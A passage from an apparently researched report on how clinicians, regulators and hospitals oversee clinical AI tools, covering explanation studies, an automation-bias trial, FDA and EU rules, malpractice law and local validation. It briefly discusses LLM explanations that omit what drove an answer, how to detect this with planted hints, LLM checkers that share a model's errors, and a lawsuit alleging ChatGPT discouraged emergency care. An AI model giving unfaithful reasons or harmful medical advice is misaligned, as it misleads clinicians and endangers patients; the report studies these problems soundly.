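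Both of those studies were small. The review's strongest evidence for example-based methods comes from a randomised comparison in which 118 participants understood and trusted altered images more than heatmaps, but the reviewers note that these participants were not experts. Studies of prostate scans suggest that the type of explanation matters. Radiologists in two of them found heatmaps inaccurate and unhelpful, while seven radiologists in a third did better with interactive explanations built on clinical concepts. Across the review, 65% of the studies had ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated about 60% at high risk of bias.

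Examples do not always work better than highlighted regions. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes an experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate when explanations marked features of the image in front of them than when the explanations used typical examples. Marked features also made the radiologists more receptive to the AI's advice, which helps when the advice is good, though they were largely unaware of this influence.

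Some favourable results come from studies in which all of the AI's advice was correct, such as *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*. In such a study, anything that makes clinicians agree with the AI more often will make them more accurate, even a confident-sounding explanation with no substance.

Better-designed studies have also found benefits. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, identified 11 in which clinicians' trust matched how good the AI was. One of these mixed correct and incorrect recommendations and found that clinicians with explanations were better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the rest. But in three of the 11, clinicians also over-relied on the AI or showed related biases, especially when an explanation was very reassuring or time was short.

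### Reasons written by a language model

The largest recent test of written explanations, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), also had the most favourable results. The researchers gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each. Every case included a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. Some radiologists worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

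Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasons scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only its diagnosis. The researchers conclude that the reasons helped physicians identify and correct errors in the model's advice. Their figures on how radiologists responded to correct and incorrect advice support that conclusion less strongly. Those figures vary with whether the accompanying explanation was correct.

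| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists followed correct advice | Radiologists followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first item) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasons as with a bare diagnosis. They followed correct advice more often with reasons, and they also received more of it, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it gave reasons and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. That five-point difference could account for up to about 4.5 points of the 7.2-point advantage for step-by-step reasons. The advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but it was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three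 were wrong. Radiologists followed wrong advice at least twice as often with a list of five diagnoses as with step-by-step reasons. The list may look complete and discourage doctors from considering other diagnoses.

The radiologists do not seem to have used GPT-4's reasoning to check its diagnoses. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it in 90.8% of cases if the step-by-step reasons were correct and in 94.0% if the reasons were faulty. They may have recognised a correct diagnosis and skimmed the rest. This did no harm in the experiment, but it means that they would often have failed to act on a mistake in the reasoning, which should be a warning.

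The experiment did not measure whether the reasons GPT-4 gave were faithful to its actual process. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that LLM explanations can be unfaithful and are therefore of little help in verifying a model's reasoning. In their data, GPT-4 never gave correct step-by-step reasons for a wrong diagnosis, because the reasons always led to the diagnosis it named. A doctor therefore cannot count on the reasons visibly failing to support a wrong diagnosis, and must know enough to find the faulty step.

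To test whether a model's stated reasons reflect how it reached its answer, a researcher can add an irrelevant hint to a case, such as a remark that a colleague suspects a stroke. If the hint changes the diagnosis but does not appear in the stated reasons, those reasons omit a cause of the answer. A doctor who sees only one answer cannot make this comparison. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, argues more generally that written rationales, like heatmaps, tend to make a system look easier to interpret than it is.

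*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) offers a similar reading of the clinical literature, in which almost every kind of explanation has changed how much weight clinicians give to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice. The paper also cautions that evidence about heatmaps may not apply to LLMs, because a chain of thought differs from an explanation added afterwards.

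### A traffic light for wrong advice

After showing that planted errors mislead trained physicians, the Lahore researchers tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 72 physicians with training in AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could open a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each one. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

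The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues with each recommendation. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions. The second was an accuracy rating for that particular recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging ratings from three LLMs. The registration, as reproduced by ClinicalTrials.Veeva, lists them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the three was also the source of the recommendations. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%.

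Physicians who saw the cues had reasoning scores 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), which does not mean that they caught 7.6% more of the errors. According to the copy of the trial record at Syfrah (2026), physicians gave the same kinds of answers as in the earlier trial and could earn up to 18 points for the final diagnosis but at most one for each other item. If the whole gain came from the three cases with planted errors, it was about 15 percentage points on each of them. Physicians may also have changed how they handled the correct recommendations, for better or worse.

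Because physicians were randomly assigned to groups, the trial is good evidence that the package as a whole helped. It can't show how much each cue contributed, since everyone in the treatment group saw both. The benchmark figure may have made physicians more sceptical of everything, or the light may have drawn their attention to the right cases. Any extra item on the screen might also have slowed them down enough to think again. Separating these effects would require a trial with one group that saw only the benchmark, one that saw only the light, and one that saw lights in random colours.

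General suspicion of a tool's recommendations helps when half of them are wrong, as in this trial. For a tool that is right nine times out of ten, the accuracy formula in the previous section implies that the cues would help only if they led clinicians to reject very little good advice.

The traffic light's task was also easier than it would be in a hospital, because the researchers had planted the errors and GPT-5.1 was rating text that differed from what it would have written. In ordinary use it would rate its own mistakes, and whatever led it to a wrong diagnosis could also lead it to approve that diagnosis.

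Suppose the benchmark is 85% and two of the three models rate a wrong recommendation at 95%. If the third rates it at 50%, the average is 80% and the light is red, so one low rating is enough to warn the doctor. If the third rates it at 70%, the average is nearly 87% and the light turns orange. The light is also orange if all three models share the error and give 95%. Most correct recommendations would get the same orange light, so the doctor has no particular reason to look harder.

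Three models checking recommendations are much better than one only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each model misses one wrong recommendation in five. If their failures are independent, all three will miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of wrong recommendations, or one in 125. If they fail on the same cases, all three will still miss one in five, so they catch no more errors than one model would.

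The models are likely to make the same errors in some situations. Developers train them on much of the same public text, which may contain an outdated guideline. All three models also receive only what the doctor typed, so they can all miss a danger that the doctor left out. A hospital could reduce the first risk by using a different kind of checker, such as a dosing rule written by pharmacists. Only a link to the patient's record, or a colleague who knows the patient, would reduce the second.

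### Whether validation matters more than explanation

In 2021, Ghassemi and colleagues argued that validation matters more than explanation. Testing a tool on thousands of patients shows how often it is wrong, and for whom, which an explanation of a single case cannot show. If the explanation is also unfaithful, clinicians may trust the tool more than they should. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) similarly recommends verification as a more reliable basis for trust. In support, it cites the 9.1-point loss of accuracy among clinicians who saw explanations in Jabbour and colleagues' trial. But clinicians without explanations lost 11.3 points, so the biased predictions caused the loss and the explanations failed to prevent it.

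Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody fully understands. *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* (Schopp, Starke and Ienca, 2025) reports interviews with 20 clinicians in Germany and Switzerland about brain stimulators that use AI to adjust themselves. Several compared these devices with conventional deep brain stimulation, which works well for Parkinson's disease even though its mechanism is only partly understood and doctors sometimes find the right settings by trial and error. The paper also quotes London's remark that the opacity of powerful models is "not radically different from routine aspects of medical decision-making".

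Validation measures average accuracy, but a doctor has to decide about one patient. A doctor who knows only that a tool is right 90% of the time has no grounds for contesting a particular output, even though some outputs will be wrong. The comparison with deep brain stimulation is also limited. Unlike a stimulator, an AI tool may contradict the neurologist's diagnosis, and the neurologist then needs a reason to change it or keep it.

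A clinician told Schopp and colleagues about a case in which an explanation exposed a model's fault. The model had relied on a hormone level to make its predictions, which the data scientist thought was an interesting discovery. The clinician recognised that the hormone level merely showed which patients were taking a medication given only to the very sick. Testing at the same hospital might not have revealed the problem, because the shortcut would have worked there too. But this was a research project in which a doctor had time to examine the model. It shows that explanations can help people who build and evaluate tools, but it is much weaker evidence that they help clinicians during a ward round.

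On present evidence, validation should decide whether a hospital uses a tool at all, and a convincing heatmap cannot make up for missing validation. Doctors also need to be able to contest individual outputs, and heatmaps have mostly failed to help them do so. The most useful reasons for this purpose may be those a doctor can check without knowing anything about the model. If an LLM recommends urgent treatment and gives a potassium of 6.8 as the reason, the doctor can check the patient's record. If the record shows 4.1, the doctor has found an error, even if the potassium value did not drive the recommendation. A physician in the trial by Everett and colleagues caught an LLM's mistake about a fever this way. Such a reason has to be true and relevant, but it matters less whether it reflects how the model reached its recommendation.

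However, a doctor can confirm every fact in a list of reasons and still miss one that the model left out. Checking also takes time that clinicians may not have, and there may be no single fact to check in a sepsis score that combines dozens of ordinary measurements.

### What clinicians ask for and what helps them

The Thai radiologists whom Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed valued heatmaps and confidence levels. They wanted to switch the heatmap on and off over an image the same size as the original, and to see which abnormality each coloured area marked. Some wanted the tool to distinguish a calcified nodule from a soft one. Others found separate heatmaps for trivial findings annoying. Several asked how the software calculated the confidence level, which one radiologist thought much less useful than the heatmap.

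Schopp and colleagues' interviewees put less weight on explanation. Only three of the 20 raised formal explanation methods, such as rankings of the inputs, without prompting. Eleven were most concerned with whether the outputs were safe, made clinical sense and benefited patients. The difference may come from the kind of work they do, since a radiologist can immediately compare a heatmap with the image, whereas a neurologist using a self-adjusting stimulator wants firm limits on what the device may do.

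In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 participants feared AI answers that are wrong but sound certain. A consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor might not feel able to question such an answer. A confidence display could help if the displayed confidence reliably fell when the tool was wrong, but it would make the problem worse if the tool was badly calibrated.

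Clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to which displays help them. In one study in Ud Din and colleagues' review, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood an explanation. The radiologists who worked with GPT-4 found all three formats about equally helpful, but those who received the list of five followed far more wrong advice. Earlier research cited in the study of arousal diagnostics found that clinicians who say they are sceptical of AI may rely on it anyway. Interviews can therefore show which displays clinicians will tolerate, but to find out whether a display prevents errors, a hospital has to test it on cases where the tool is wrong.

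Some of the Thai radiologists' existing practices have better support. Several said that they read the X-ray and formed a preliminary diagnosis before looking at the AI's marks, then rechecked the image wherever the two disagreed. Over four years, they had also learned which findings their software often got wrong, and they rechecked those. New colleagues lack this knowledge, as does everyone just after a software update.

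Clinicians can also miss a correct diagnosis if they trust AI too little. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites controlled studies of AI second opinions in which clinicians ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice. Most of Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong's participants thought this was also true of their own field. When clinicians trust AI too little, an explanation that persuades them to accept a correct finding is useful even if it doesn't expose errors, but it is also dangerous because it is equally persuasive when the finding is wrong.

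Designers can also force clinicians to think before they accept an answer, for example with the diagnose-first rule that Xu and colleagues recommend. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* reports that such designs reduce over-reliance but make the software less pleasant to use. That is a serious obstacle on a busy ward. One AI expert in the Thai study objected to even a single extra click, because a doctor who does a task 100 times would have to click 100 more times.

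## Review by the clinician as a legal safeguard

US device law exempts some decision-support software on the ground that a clinician can check its advice. EU law requires developers of high-risk AI to make human oversight possible, and negligence law usually holds the treating clinician responsible for the final decision. All three rely on the clinician having the information and time to find the tool's mistakes.

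### The US exemption

In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed certain software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exemption, sets out four criteria:

1. The software is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as an electrocardiograph.
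2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

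To qualify, software has to meet all four criteria. The first rules out nearly all image-reading tools, including software that examines blood cells on digital slides. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify either. For tools that give clinicians advice based on the written record, the fourth criterion often determines whether a regulator checks the tool or leaves that to its users.

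FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for. They should list the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and what quality they must have. They should also describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, with enough detail for a clinician to judge whether the data resemble local patients. The description should identify subgroups in which performance is untested or varies widely. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and warn of missing or unexpected values. FDA asks developers to put the most useful facts first to avoid overloading clinicians. These recommendations apply even to proprietary software.

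A clinician who had all this information would know most of what the public summaries of AI devices leave out. But the guidance is not binding, and a developer that considers its product exempt need not submit it to FDA, so the company is the first to judge whether its own disclosure is good enough. The criterion also concerns only what the clinician is able to review. FDA notes that some developers may need to run usability tests, but a tool could meet the criterion even if nobody on the ward ever opened the explanation.

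### What changed in January 2026

FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, read the third criterion more strictly. JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* reports that software failed the criterion if it gave one specific output or supported time-critical decisions. NAMSA's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited Final Guidance for Clinical Decision Support Software* explains that FDA thought automation bias might occur when software offers a single answer instead of a list. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions that are not in the statute.

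FDA issued a revised version on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. FDA reissued the document on 29 January to delete leftover references to time-critical decisions that did not fit the revision.

| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails the third criterion | Still fails it, but FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
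| Time-critical use | Fails the third criterion | No longer fails the third criterion, but fails the fourth |
| Automation bias | Discussed under the third criterion and linked to single answers | Discussed under the fourth criterion and linked to urgency |

FDA's position on urgent decisions has changed less than it appears to have. FDA still holds that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the software's advice, so the software remains a device. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA's slides for a public webinar, Faruq and Deoras (2026) give the example of a tool that predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against this tool. If the same tool predicted an event in the next 24 hours, it would fail the fourth criterion.

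The change on single recommendations matters more. Software that gives only one recommendation is still legally a device, but its maker can now sell it without FDA review if only one option is appropriate. The developer judges first whether that is the case, and if that judgement is wrong, the clinician may never see the alternative. But lists may be no safer, since the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment followed wrong advice more often when it came in a list.

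### Three tools under the fourth criterion

One of FDA's examples of exempt software recommends treatments for end-stage kidney disease. It takes the diagnosis, test results and demographics from the patient's record and matches them to a practice guideline. The screen shows which guideline was used, how the patient meets the conditions for each treatment, and which inputs are missing. A doctor who sees that the tool used an old test result can discount its advice. If a similar tool recommended one particular antibiotic, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, it would fall under the new policy on single recommendations.

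An opaque risk score is much less likely to qualify. Software that checks for sepsis and raises an alert fails the third and fourth criteria, no matter how much its developer discloses, because it gives a specific output for an urgent decision. The FDA doesn't name any products, but on this reading, alerts like the Epic model's would count as a device function.

For less urgent scores, the outcome depends on what the developer discloses. FDA describes a tool that reads the patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and states its purpose, users and patient population. The tool still fails the fourth criterion because the doctor can't see which items it took from the record, whether the developer tested it on separate data, the mix of sites, breast densities and ethnic groups, or which variables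 drove the recommendation. A neural network might pass if its developer supplied all this and displayed scores for how much each variable contributed. Those scores could satisfy the requirement to show which variables drove the recommendation without helping the doctor catch an error.

The guidance does not mention large language models. Suppose a doctor types a case into an LLM and receives a recommended treatment with links to three journal articles. Typed text is acceptable under the first criterion, but a photograph of the patient's rash would be a problem. The second criterion is harder to meet because the FDA expects the underlying information to come from guidelines, peer-reviewed studies or similarly verified sources. An LLM restricted to a library of current guidelines might meet it, but one that also draws on its general training text probably would not.

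Whether the citations meet the fourth criterion depends on the information supplied with them. FDA considers that a tool that ranks cancer drugs meets it if the tool explains how it selected the studies, gives the full reports, summarises the strength of each and identifies those that best match the patient. A tool that ranks depression treatments without giving the full reports or identifying the best-matching studies does not. Three bare links have the same gaps as the depression tool. The doctor also cannot be sure that the answer came from the linked articles, since an LLM can attach a citation to a conclusion it reached in another way. A general-purpose chatbot's status as a device also depends on whether its maker intends it for medical use, which is open to dispute.

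### Human oversight in the EU

The US exemption lets review by the clinician replace review by FDA, whereas the EU's AI Act requires human oversight in addition to an assessment before sale. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable them to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system.

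Article 26 puts duties on the deployer, the person or organisation that uses the system professionally, which will usually be the hospital. The deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Any input data it controls must be relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use and report if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

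The requirement of authority matters because a nurse whose hospital demands a set response to every alert cannot override the model, however well she understands it. But neither article specifies how much time the overseer must have for each case, a factor that FDA treats as decisive. Awareness of automation bias is also weak protection by itself, since the trained physicians in the Lahore trial still followed planted errors. Much therefore depends on what the provider puts in the instructions that Article 13 requires.

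These duties do not yet apply to AI medical devices. DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* says they were originally due to apply to AI in products such as medical devices on 2 August 2027. The *AI Digital Health Newsletter* from MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, reports that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone this to 2 August 2028. The amendments have since become law. According to IntuitionLabs' *EU Digital Omnibus*, the amended Article 113(c) sets the new date for Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3 of the Act, which include Articles 14 and 26.

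Industry groups wanted more than a delay and asked lawmakers to apply the AI requirements only through the existing device regulations. The final compromise kept medical devices under both sets of rules, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Some low-risk devices that makers certify themselves may fall outside the high-risk category. Baker McKenzie's *Medical Device AI in Limbo* (2026) describes a separate proposal to revise the device regulations, which would leave makers of AI devices with only a few token duties under the AI Act. If lawmakers adopted it, Articles 14 and 26 might never apply directly to these products.

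### Following or overriding the advice

A patient who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the clinician owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused the injury. In England, even if a decision turns out to be wrong, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept the practice and that opinion is logically defensible. These are the Bolam and Bolitho tests, from cases of 1957 and 1997. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, applies them to AI and concludes that a tool's better average accuracy does not oblige a doctor to follow it. Even if a tool outperforms the average doctor, it may not outperform a particular doctor treating a particular patient.

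Berz would expect a doctor to follow an AI tool's advice, or explain why not, only if a regulator has approved the tool, a body such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, the patient falls within its intended use, and the doctor can understand the reason for the recommendation in clinical terms. This proposal is not settled law. If a doctor follows an endorsed tool that misses a brain tumour, Berz considers the reliance reasonable at first sight. The doctor's defence is weaker if the tool's instructions warned about such cases or the patient's condition called for more tests.

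Physicians in the United States generally remain liable for negligence, though hospitals may share that liability and vendors have limited exposure, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). The Doctors Company's *Will Courts Hold Physicians Accountable for AI Decisions?* observes that courts are only beginning to consider AI cases and that the early ones rely on ordinary malpractice principles. An early legal analysis, reported in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, concluded that doctors were safest if they used AI only to confirm existing decisions. That approach would protect doctors, but they would gain little from the tool when it was right and the usual practice was wrong.

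Experiments with potential jurors suggest that following AI carries less legal risk than this analysis implied. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose patient was harmed after the physician accepted or rejected an AI recommendation. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely on medical experts instead of juries. The patient had ovarian cancer and received either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was, from 1 to 7.

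| Dose the physician gave | AI's advice | US laypeople | German laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Agreed | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Disagreed | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Agreed | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Disagreed | 4.74 | 4.73 |

For US participants, agreement with the AI raised the rating by about 0.4 points whichever dose the physician gave. For German laypeople, it made a significant difference only with the standard dose. For the 248 German physicians, it did so only with the nonstandard dose, which they judged more reasonable when AI had recommended it. The shifts are small, and all the average ratings are on the favourable side of the scale. The researchers also excluded nearly half of the US participants for failing attention checks or not finishing. Even so, the results give doctors a reason to follow the tool, which is a difficulty for laws that rely on them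 to overrule it.

Radiologists may face greater legal risk when they miss an abnormality that AI flagged than when AI missed it too. A study led by Michael Bernstein, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), asked more than 1,300 people to judge radiologists who had missed an abnormality. According to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, an account of the study by the vendor AZmed, 72.9% of participants held the radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed that AI had flagged, compared with 50.0% when AI had also missed it. For lung cancer, the shares were 78.7% and 63.5%.

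These judgements were less harsh when people knew about the tool's mistakes, as AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* also reports. When the researchers disclosed that half of the AI's positive findings were false, the share holding the radiologist liable in the brain bleed case fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. Most device summaries omit the equivalent figure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of positive findings that are correct. A radiologist who dismissed a flag because the tool often raised false ones may therefore be unable to prove in court that it did.

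How a radiologist works with the tool can matter as much. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a follow-up in which the team gave nearly 300 mock jurors a case where a radiologist had missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, leaving the patient with irreversible damage. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reading the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice and made the same mistake. A hospital could respond by requiring two readings, but this would take time, and the second may add little if it is done mainly to look diligent. AJMC (2026) notes that the benefit of a second reading might not extend to cases in which AI also misses the abnormality. All these experiments used hypothetical cases, so real trials could turn out differently.

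### When nobody disclosed the defect

In 1947, two patients at an English hospital became paralysed after spinal injections. Disinfectant had seeped into the anaesthetic through invisible cracks in its glass ampoules. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the court found no negligence, because doctors at the time did not know that this could happen. A clinician who follows an AI tool with a hidden fault could make a similar argument, since English law, as Berz notes, does not impose liability for risks that were unknown at the time. The argument is much weaker if the fault is described in the tool's instructions or in professional guidance.

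The same distinction affects what a doctor must tell the patient. Berz argues that if a tool has a known weakness in a group the patient belongs to, the added risk of misdiagnosis may be significant enough that the doctor has to mention it. If nobody has tested the tool in that group, there may be no such duty. This is fair to the doctor, who can't report a result that doesn't exist, but it also means that if the developer never runs the test, nobody has a bad result to disclose.

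If the doctor acted reasonably, the patient has to seek compensation from the hospital or the developer, and the missing information makes the claim harder to prove. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review, points out that opacity makes it hard to establish what caused an error. The patient may need the software version, the input data, the displayed output and the validation results, which patients don't normally have. Berz answers that courts can draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that should have kept or produced it. This helps against a hospital that deleted its logs, but less so if the patient has sued only the hospital and the developer has the evidence.

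A contract can make it harder to hold the developer liable. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, a US case, the licence for heart-disease prevention software left the clinic with final responsibility for interpreting scans and making diagnoses. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, the court held that the developer therefore owed no duty of care in negligence on those matters. Such terms can limit whom patients can sue successfully, even though patients do not sign the licences.

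The law firm also suggests that companies state in marketing and training that their AI supplements medical judgement and does not replace it. Such statements may be true, but they do not help the clinician check the AI's advice. A hospital with enough bargaining power could refuse to accept final responsibility unless the company provides test results, notice of updates and compensation for undisclosed faults. One ruling on one licence does not show how other courts would treat such terms, or a developer that concealed a known fault.

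A developer cannot argue that a clinician was responsible when no clinician took part. MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* describes a lawsuit against OpenAI by Scott Winters, a Florida pastor who had a nearly fatal pulmonary embolism. He alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly discouraged him from seeking emergency care. If a doctor had passed on the same advice, Winters would probably have made his claim against the doctor first.

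### The comparison with drugs and tests

Clinicians can reasonably object that they carry the responsibility without the means to exercise it. The problem is clearest with urgent alerts. The FDA treats a sepsis alert as a device partly because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check it. Yet even if the FDA authorised the alert, the clinician would still make the decision, and a doctor who ignored a correct alert could still face a negligence claim. Berz accepts much of this objection. She considers it unreasonable to expect clinicians to assess a complex system's architecture and statistical validity on their own, and would shift part of the burden to those who design, approve and endorse it.

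The usual reply is that doctors already rely on things they do not understand. Few could explain the chemistry of a potassium test, and they prescribe drugs without having read the trials in detail. They can do so because other people have tested the product and set limits on its use. A doctor does not need to know how a tool works internally, but does need to know what its results mean for the patient. Berz gives the example of mammograms for women without symptoms. If 1% of these women have breast cancer, and the test detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women, a woman who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of having cancer. A doctor who mistakes the 90% detection rate for her risk will misinform her, even if the doctor understands X-rays well.

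The comparison between AI and drugs also depends on AI being tested as rigorously as drugs are. Berz argues that doctors can trust that an approved drug has met clear standards of safety and efficacy, while European and British conformity marks give no such assurance about AI. The US record is not obviously better, since Abulibdeh and colleagues could link few authorised AI devices to a registered trial. A model's accuracy can also change with local patients and data, as the Epic sepsis model's did, whereas a tablet has the same contents in every hospital.

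The argument that clinicians need not check a tool's advice because experts have already validated the tool fails for software exempt from device regulation, unless someone other than FDA has done the validation. The exemption rests on the clinician's ability to check the advice, so a developer cannot consistently claim it while making this argument. Endorsement by a body such as NICE, as Berz proposes, would supply some of the missing validation, and doctors could then rely on the tool within stated limits, as they do with a drug. Berz also proposes that doctors be able to interpret each output using heatmaps or contribution scores. This condition has less support because such displays have mostly failed to help clinicians catch errors.

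## Oversight by hospitals and regulators after installation

Clinicians cannot test a tool during a consultation, so their hospital has to test it. A hospital can review the product before purchase, run it on local patients without showing clinicians the output, choose the alert threshold, monitor the results and withdraw the tool if it performs badly. The vendor holds some of the information these steps require, but the rest does not exist until the hospital collects it.

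### Before clinicians see a score

A purchasing committee needs to know what the tool predicts, how the developer defined a case, which inputs it uses, and how it performed at specific thresholds and in specific patient groups. The vendor has most of this information, but the committee has to supply the rest, such as how common the condition is locally and whether staff record the inputs early enough for a prediction to be useful. Without these facts, the committee may buy a model that requires a blood result the hospital usually gets six hours after the prediction is needed.

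Accuracy alone does not show that a purchase will help. Zahran and colleagues cite a prospective study in which software for detecting bleeding in the brain did not shorten radiologists' reporting times. They also found that competing stroke packages differ systematically depending on the scanner, the size of the damaged area and the image quality. A good result at a neighbouring hospital with another product or scanner is therefore weak evidence that a purchase will help. The committee has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, so that is the time to ask for exportable logs, notice of updates and the right to publish test results.

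In a silent run, the software scores current patients without showing the scores to anyone treating them, and staff later compare the scores with what happened. Testing on stored records is quicker, but they may contain results or diagnoses entered hours after the event. A model tested with these entries can seem more accurate than it would have been at the time. A silent run also prevents alerts from changing the outcomes they are checked against. Once alerts are live, a nurse may respond to one by treating a patient who then never deteriorates, and the records will show a false alarm even if the treatment prevented the deterioration.

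The hospital has the outcome data, but it may need the vendor's help to extract every score with its time and version number. Reviewers must also check patients the tool did not flag, because the charts of flagged patients alone let them calculate the positive predictive value (PPV) but not the number of missed cases. Clinicians do not see the alerts during a silent run, so the hospital has to study their responses after launch.

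The results also help the hospital choose a threshold. Suppose a silent run covers 60 patients with sepsis. At a threshold of 20, the model raises 180 alerts and identifies 36 of these patients. At 10, it raises 400 alerts and identifies 48. The lower threshold finds 12 more patients but adds 220 alerts, or about 18 for each extra patient. Ward managers have to judge whether staff can handle the additional alerts, because the vendor does not know how many nurses work at night. A hospital that accepts the default threshold does so without seeing how it affects the number of alerts and missed patients. Zahran and colleagues consider local validation necessary wherever a threshold influences decisions about clot-dissolving drugs or clot removal.

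### How little a small hospital can measure

Suppose a hospital admits 300 patients a month and 2% of them, or six, have confirmed sepsis. If the model flags four of the six, its measured sensitivity is 67%, but with so few cases the true figure could be very different. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for a model that keeps flagging two-thirds of cases. The intervals are calculated with Wilson's formula, which suits small samples.

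| Time this hospital needs | Confirmed cases | Cases flagged | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 | 4 | 30% to 90% |
| 3 months | 18 | 12 | 44% to 84% |
| 1 year | 72 | 48 | 55% to 76% |
| 8 years 4 months | 600 | 400 | 63% to 70% |

After one month, the hospital cannot distinguish a poor model from an excellent one. It could decide to investigate whenever the model catches two or fewer of six cases. If the true sensitivity is still two-thirds, chance alone will trigger an investigation in 10% of months, or about once a year. If the sensitivity has halved to one-third, the rule will trigger an investigation in only 68% of months.

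Testing for bias is even harder because there are fewer cases in each group. If one patient in six belongs to a minority group, the hospital sees about 12 sepsis cases from that group in a year. If the model catches eight of them, the 95% confidence interval for the share it catches runs from 39% to 86%. The hospital could report that it had tested for bias and found no difference, even though the model might be missing cases at twice the rate in one group as in the other.

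A small hospital can get better estimates by pooling its results with those of other hospitals that run the same version of the software, though pooling hides differences between hospitals. It can also track measures that do not require confirmed cases, such as the number of alerts, the average score and the share of patients with missing inputs. If alerts double from 30 to 60 a month, staff will know within weeks that something has changed, but they will still have to find the cause.

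### Why override rates are not enough

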